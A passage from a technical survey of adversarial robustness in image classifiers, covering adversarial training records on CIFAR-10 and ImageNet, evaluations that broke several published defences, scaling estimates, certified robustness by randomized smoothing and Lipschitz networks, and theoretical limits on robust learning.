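Even with perfect measurements, a trend across 18 networks would only be a correlation. Adversarial training could produce both robustness and smaller regions without either causing the other. The theory of non-robust features might also explain why the whole region shrinks, although Salvatore and colleagues argue that it can't. A network that ignores many fragile patterns would need larger and more organised changes before it became confident, and samples made that way would probably vary in fewer directions.

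An earlier study involving two of the same three researchers found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through the input space and searched each slice for images that the network assigned to a class with 50% probability. If the search succeeds only in slices with at least $s$ dimensions, the region has about $D - s$ dimensions. By this measure, networks whose regions had more dimensions did better on noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded images. More training data and wider networks also went with more dimensions. The exception was averaging several networks, which improved performance but reduced the number of dimensions.

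Fort and colleagues did not test resistance to attacks, so the two trends can both be right. They do rule out the idea that larger class regions make a network less robust in general. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have smaller regions, so to test the claim about attacks, researchers would have to train networks that way and then attack them.

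## What defences have achieved so far

Adversarial training, one of the oldest defences, still has the best record. The best networks trained this way now withstand the standard CIFAR-10 attack on about three quarters of the test images, up from less than half in 2017. Many other defences looked equally strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

### The record on the standard test

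The standard test runs AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table lists some milestones in order of robust accuracy. A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually wide layers, and the numbers in its name give its depth and width.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0% |
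| PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | about 87% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Modified WideResNet | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

MeanSparse adjusts a network after training to remove small variations in its features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the RobustBench ranking in July 2026 and found the last network still at the top. It beats the vision transformer by 0.31 points, or 31 images, so the two are practically level. The ranking is also becoming dated, since its newest model is from 2024.

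On ImageNet, at the usual limit of 4/255, the top entry has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. On CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the best robust accuracy at 8/255 is only 44.78%.

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from more training data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add millions more generated by diffusion models. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report that a vision transformer trained only on the original images had a robust accuracy of 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. When generated images made up nine tenths of the training data, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

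Small networks trained with little compute are still much less robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast form of adversarial training that reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet18. This was the best result among the fast methods it compared, and the only method that scored higher needs several times as much compute.

### Why many defences failed

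*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them deprived the attacker of useful gradients, so PGD, a gradient-based attack, could no longer find the adversarial examples, even though they still existed.

A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the network. Values of 106 and 107 both become 96, so the slope is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. But an attacker allowed to change each value by up to 8 can raise 106 to 114, which rounds to 128, so the defence enlarges the change from 8 to 32.

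Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. The attacker runs the defence normally but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the attacker can simply pretend that the step leaves the image unchanged.
- Others change the image or the network at random, so that each gradient is different. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
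- Others process the image through a long loop, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on the way back. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need its gradient.

These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training and did not hide their gradients. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of these two, kept 47% accuracy.

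Hidden gradients leave signs an evaluator can check for. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker who knows the network's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably flawed, and the measured robustness can't be trusted.

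Defenders face a harder task than attackers, who need only one method that works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends that researchers test their own defences with adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. The defence may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each image, as long as the attacker knows how it generates them. Running existing attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because their designers tuned those settings on earlier defences.

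Even adaptive tests often overestimate a defence's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so its scores are most reliable for adversarially trained networks with usable gradients and least reliable for defences with unusual components.

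### A broken defence: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One defence of the second sort seemed not to need adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which would still be records.

The defence has three parts:

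1. It makes four copies of the image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network classifies all four copies together.
2. It collects separate predictions from the network's intermediate layers. An attack that makes the final layer see a car often leaves the earlier layers seeing a dog.
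3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. After rescaling the scores, CrossMax takes a middle or high-ranking score for each class, such as the median, instead of the average.

The median protects against an attack on a single predictor. Suppose three predictors each give "dog" a score of 5 and "car" a score of 3. If an attacker raises one predictor's score for "car" to 20, the average for "car" becomes 8.7 and the answer changes, but the median is still 3.

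Taking the median also hides useful gradients from the attacker. If the attacker raises one predictor's score for "car" from 3 to 4 and the median doesn't move, the gradient doesn't reflect the change, even though raising a second predictor's score as well would move the median. An attacker can get around this by following the gradient of the average score, which rises whenever any predictor's score does. The random noise and shifts make the gradients even less reliable.

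*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) re-evaluated the defence with attacks adapted to it. Robust accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to about 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. The test used only 100 images, so the true CIFAR-10 figure could be from about 6% to 19%, which is still far below the original claim.

The attackers' first version mistakenly let some perturbations exceed the limit, as Fort pointed out in a 2025 note. The figures above are the corrected ones. The defence therefore keeps some robustness at this limit, unlike an ordinary network.

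Fort and Lakshminarayanan also had reason to trust their defence because people could recognise the target class in perturbations made against it, as they can with adversarially trained networks. They hypothesised that a model with this property would also be robust. The re-evaluation shows that recognisable perturbations are not enough to establish robustness.

The highest score from 2026 needs similar caution. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) added a new final layer to the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues and reported that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. It computes these examples partly from the other images being classified together, which it groups using the old layer's predictions. A tiny change to an image can switch its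 group and abruptly move the examples, which makes the gradient misleading.

Wang acknowledged the problem, attacked two smoother substitutes for the model, and ran a search that needs no gradients. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues overturned many other serious attempts. Wang also used only a quarter of the test images and a different attack procedure, so the 76.4% can't be ranked directly against the scores in the table.

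### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training would solve CIFAR-10 if researchers simply did more of it. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $F$ is the Fréchet distance between generated and real images, which would be zero for a perfect generator. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the third depends only on the quality of the images. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

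$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

Their record network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. If $F$ is 1.65, the value for their best generator, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, and the predicted robust accuracy is 73.7%. The accuracy measured with AutoAttack was 73.71%. The match is a little lucky, because the formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack that usually gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

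The third term accounts for most of the loss, and neither a larger network nor more images of the same quality can reduce it. With unlimited network size and unlimited images of that quality, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 84%. Reaching the plateau near 90% also requires a perfect image generator, which would reduce the loss to 0.48 and raise the predicted accuracy to 89.8%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. 25,000 of the fast AI chips available in 2024 would need roughly 3,000 years to do that many. Their record network needed about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations by their own rule of thumb, so the estimate extrapolates to about 700 million times as much computation.

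An extrapolation this long can't be precise. With the published constants, the formula gives about 85.7% at $10^{25}$ operations and 88.7% at $10^{30}$, so multiplying the computation by 100,000 adds only three points. The curve levels off slightly below the 90.46% estimated for people, so it comes close to human level but never reaches it. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in a constant greatly changes the estimate of the computation required. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same kind of data levels off at about 87%.

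The fit also covers only one family of networks and one training method. A better method could follow a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and designs instead of more scale. They improved on an earlier record holder by choosing the size of the network more carefully. Their network was less than a third as large and scored about one point higher with the same amount of computation, because the earlier one had been too big for the amount of data it trained on.

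The later scores suggest that new designs have helped only a little so far. Wu and colleagues' smaller vision transformer reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for a WideResNet three times its size. Training the transformer three times as long raised its score to 72.52%, and a larger version trained for even longer reached 74.97%. This larger transformer and the MeanSparse network beat Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network by 1.3 and 1.6 points respectively, but both are well short of the 84% plateau that the formula predicts with existing image generators. A perfect score is also unrealistic on this test, because some images are invalid, meaning they no longer show their original class.

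### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom say how accurate an ordinary network of the same design would be. Bunzel made this comparison for 184 of the 186 RobustBench models:

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to an ordinary network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
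| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design, so he used a related design instead. For example, he compared WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The exact matches are more trustworthy, but only ten of them are for CIFAR-100. The comparison may also understate how much accuracy the defences sacrifice, because about a quarter of the CIFAR models trained on additional data that the ordinary networks probably didn't have.

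The gap is smaller for the strongest models but still matters in practice. The top robust network on CIFAR-10 gets 6.4% of clean images wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network of any design. On ImageNet, the top robust network is 12.2 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

Clean and robust accuracy can rise or fall together. Many networks are trained with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its answer, with the strength of the penalty set by a parameter called β. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3. Larger networks and longer training improved both scores, and their final network has the highest clean accuracy in the table of milestones.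 Making a network robust still reduces its clean accuracy, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on how the network is trained.

### Whether robustness carries over to other changes

Robustness to one kind of perturbation only partly carries over to others. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on L-infinity attacks gives limited protection under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) later tested ten RobustBench models against attacks under several norms and found that robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower when an attacker could use whichever norm worked best. The ten were not the strongest models available, and several dated from 2020 and 2021, so the loss may differ for the current best models.

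Some attacks change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It is uncertain how vulnerable networks are to these attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced one and compared it with the standard set of attacks in 13 CIFAR-10 tests. Most of the tests used robust networks and allowed at most 20 changed pixels. The new attack succeeded on 455 images where the standard set failed, but failed on 263 where the standard set succeeded. Testing with either the new attack or the standard set alone therefore overestimates how robust the networks are.

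Attacks without a norm limit also often succeed against adversarially trained models, as the recolouring attack NCF did in tests by Fazlija and colleagues. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this failure to generalise to other kinds of attack as one of the main limits of adversarial training, and concludes that no existing defence is satisfactory against the range of attacks that deployed image-and-text systems face.

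Training on ordinary image damage can be just as specific. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks trained further on blurred images became better at classifying new blurred images but hardly changed on noisy ones. Networks trained on noise showed the reverse. Adversarial training can have broader benefits. In the medical study by Mouton and colleagues, it also helped with most kinds of degraded images.

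## Proved guarantees and proved limits

A defence that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness avoids this risk through a proof that no perturbation of a given image, up to a stated size, changes the prediction. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how large a perturbation the majority can withstand.

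### A guarantee from a vote

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Suppose $f$ gives the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ keeps its answer under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

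$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

For σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.33 and −2.33, so $R = 0.125 \times 4.65$, or about 0.58.

With two classes, the proof is short:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The two clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change.
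2. Among all classifiers that give class A a share $p_A$ of the votes at $x$, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. All its wrong answers lie on the side towards which the cloud moves.
3. For that classifier, class A's share at $x+\delta$ is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$.
4. This share stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

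In the example, class A's share starts at 99%. It is at least 91% at a distance of 0.25 and at least 63% at 0.5, but could fall to 50% at 0.58. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from an image to an ordinary network's nearest error. Here it guarantees that the vote won't change within a certain distance, though the underlying network may be as fragile as before. No larger radius can be proved from the class probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

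Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues' program classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on $p_A$. The chance that it certifies too large a radius is at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is only 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Larger radii need more noise, which obscures the image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

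*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical drawbacks of randomized smoothing. Certifying one image typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, and the network usually has to be trained on noisy images first. Without that training, its answers vary too much under the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves an ImageNet-sized image an L2 distance of about 97.

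### How much researchers can certify

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least $r$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. A confidently wrong model can also have a certificate, which is why the definition requires correct classification. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

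The table compares the original results with two later versions of smoothing:

| Test and L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 73.4% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 39.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
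| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to represent clean and noisy versions of a picture in the same way. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) removed the noise with a diffusion model and trained the classifier on pictures that it had restored badly. Lei and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100, so their 74% is compatible with a true figure from about 65% to 82%.

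DensePure, an older method, has a published score of 67.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0. When Lei and colleagues ran it with five votes per noisy copy, it scored 38.4% and took 52 minutes per image, compared with under two minutes for their own best model.

The certified changes are small. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it changes each value by about two thirds of a step. A radius of 1.0 is only a third of the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet models. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be compared more directly at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, where the best certified accuracy in the table is 62.8% and the 20 models in Bunzel's survey averaged 76.36% under attack.

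### Guarantees built into the network

Another approach needs no random sampling. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input a distance $t$ never moves the output more than $Lt$. If a network's class scores have this property, no perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change its answer. With a lead of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the radius is about 0.35, and computing it takes one run of the network. Smoothing works for a similar reason: applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a class's share of the votes gives a function with Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$.

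Ordinary networks with only standard, non-attention layers also have Lipschitz constants, but the provable bounds are usually far too large to help. The simplest bound multiplies the constants of the layers, so 20 layers, each with a constant of 2, give a bound of about a million. Researchers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances and so have a constant of exactly 1.

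*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, a smaller version had a clean accuracy of 92.7%, with certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. On ImageNet, the largest model reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 0.14, but a version trained for a radius of 1.0 reached 22.4% at that radius, less than half of Lei and colleagues' score. Transformers are harder to certify this way because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

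A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found flaws in one published certifier. In a demonstration of these flaws, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. A common method for calculating the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes the certified radius too large.

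*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.5% at a radius of 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5, well above those in the table. The same concern applies to these figures, which are not strict guarantees because the Lipschitz constant of part of the model is estimated instead of bounded.

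### L-infinity guarantees shrink with dimension

An L2 guarantee also covers L-infinity perturbations, but only very small ones. For an input with $d$ values, a radius of $R$ protects against changes of up to $R/\sqrt d$ per value. Covering the usual L-infinity limits would therefore require an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. Even the ImageNet guarantee at radius 2.0 covers changes of only about 1.3/255 per value.

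Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best distribution in that class. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes converting L2 guarantees as the way to get state-of-the-art L-infinity results.

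Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that certifying an L-infinity radius $\varepsilon$ requires noise whose standard deviation on almost every pixel grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Constants aside, that is 1.74 for the usual CIFAR-10 limit, more than the whole range from black to white. They conclude that as $d$ grows, the noise will eventually hide the content of the image.

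That conclusion depends on how much new detail the extra pixels add. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If a picture's width and height are doubled by repeating pixels, averaging each block of four halves the noise, so σ can double. The L2 radius then doubles too, which cancels the growth in $\sqrt d$. In real high-resolution photographs, the extra pixels add some new detail but also partly repeat information from nearby pixels.

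These theorems limit only the robustness that smoothing can certify. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states that the limit holds for methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. Methods that collect more information about the classifier might certify more, though one such method was 100 times slower. Exact verification uses no noise, but it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the computation can become unmanageable as networks grow.

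### Robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model. In their main setting, each class is a spherical Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. One example can be enough for high accuracy on unperturbed inputs, while the number needed for robustness against L-infinity attacks grows roughly as $\sqrt d$.

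A classifier can need more training data to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images accurately. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier that uses the values from one cat image as its weights classifies about 99.9% of new images correctly, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 exploits that noise and cuts accuracy to about 2%. Averaging ten cat images to get the weights removes much of the noise, and accuracy under the same attack exceeds 99%.

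Robustness is possible in this setting, but it takes more data. The theorem assumes that the data form round clouds, which photographs do not, so it can't predict how many photographs a network needs. But Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on image datasets, and the large gains from generated training images also suggest that robustness requires more data. Certified training benefits from more data too, with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

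### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. The paper's example has one strong feature and many weak ones. For instance, the strong feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but with the wrong sign 5% of the time. Each of 3,072 weak features might average +0.054 for cats and −0.054 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features then identifies the animal 99.9% of the time.

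An attacker who can change each value by 0.108 can make a cat's weak values look exactly like a dog's. After the attack, 95% of cats have a cat's first value and a dog's weak values, as do 5% of ordinary dogs. A classifier that gets only 1% of dogs wrong can therefore call at most a fifth of such inputs "cat", so it recognises at most 19% of the attacked cats. A classifier that uses only the first value gets 95% right with or without the attack.

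The conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for this data, but only because the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that photographs also contain many weak, reversible patterns. But if the visible object alone is enough to label nearly every photograph, a robust classifier would lose little accuracy by ignoring those patterns.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues made a related reply in 2020, in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If every cat image is at least $2r$ from every dog image, a cat image changed by less than $r$ is still closer to its original than to any dog image. A classifier that chooses the class with the nearest member is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to such changes. The researchers found that CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ by at least about 0.21 in some colour value, nearly seven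 times the usual limit of 8/255 on adversarial changes.

So the CIFAR-10 photographs do not force a trade-off at that limit. But this doesn't show how to find a classifier that also works on new photographs, since labeling each one by its nearest training image is inaccurate. The measurement also leaves out images that nobody has photographed. Bartoldson and colleagues found perturbations within 8/255 that turned a horse into what people saw as a dog, so some images that people would call "dog" are closer to some horses than the dataset suggests.

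Newer theorems help to show when the conflict arises:

- Emmanouilidis and colleagues build on a result that a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in a small region and other classes rarely come near it. They turn this into a test for Gaussian classes, using their averages and spreads. For photographs, they apply the theory to a network's internal representation, which has to be close to such a mixture.
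- *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that these simplified transformers lose a fixed amount of clean accuracy after adversarial training, even with unlimited data, except in a special case. Gaussian classes always overlap somewhat, so this is compatible with the reply about separated classes.
- Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, limit the size of the loss. For two classes and a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers, the robust classifier differs from the most accurate one by a distance of order ε or $\sqrt\varepsilon$, depending on how regular the most accurate one is.

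The distance in the last theorem is a geometric distance between the classifiers' regions, so it does not translate directly into percentage points on CIFAR-10. The theorem does suggest that some of the conflict comes from classifiers that are too simple, because with a flexible enough classifier, the distance shrinks to zero as the permitted perturbation does.

### A robust classifier may be infeasible to find

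Even if a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved this for an artificial task in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). An ordinary linear classifier for the task is easy to learn. A modest number of examples also contains enough information to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class can find it.

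The theorem covers statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through approximate averages. Many standard training methods fit this description because they update a network using gradients averaged over examples. The task's robust pattern lies in a direction that such averages barely reveal. An algorithm that examines individual examples in a cleverer way might not be bound by this limit.

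Nobody has shown that the robust patterns in photographs are hidden in this way. Adversarial training produces networks that withstand the standard attack on about three quarters of CIFAR-10 images, so at least part of the solution is computationally feasible. The theorem does not settle whether the remaining errors come from a computational barrier or just from inadequate methods.

### Smooth fitting needs large models

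Bubeck and Sellke linked robustness to the number of parameters in 2021, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training labels more closely than the true pattern would allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and a typical length of about 1, the model's Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

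$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network can fit the labels of $n$ training examples with about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is roughly 150 million parameters rather than 50,000. The largest networks already have that many, at least before researchers add generated images, which increases $n$.

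The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a way that makes smooth functions nearly constant on most of them, as in the geometric results for spheres. Most of the variation in photographs is in far fewer than $d$ directions. If the 98 directions that account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 are a better measure of dimension, the estimate falls to about 5 million parameters. A model can also avoid the limit by not memorising noise. Nakkiran's network for black and white images stayed robust when training stopped before it had learned the wrong labels.

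A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist near real images, because the steep parts of the function may be elsewhere. Increasing a model's size doesn't guarantee robustness either. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on only the original CIFAR-10 images, increasing it from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Training the larger model on generated images as well raised certified accuracy to 54.9%, and then doubling the model's size added only 0.9 percentage points.
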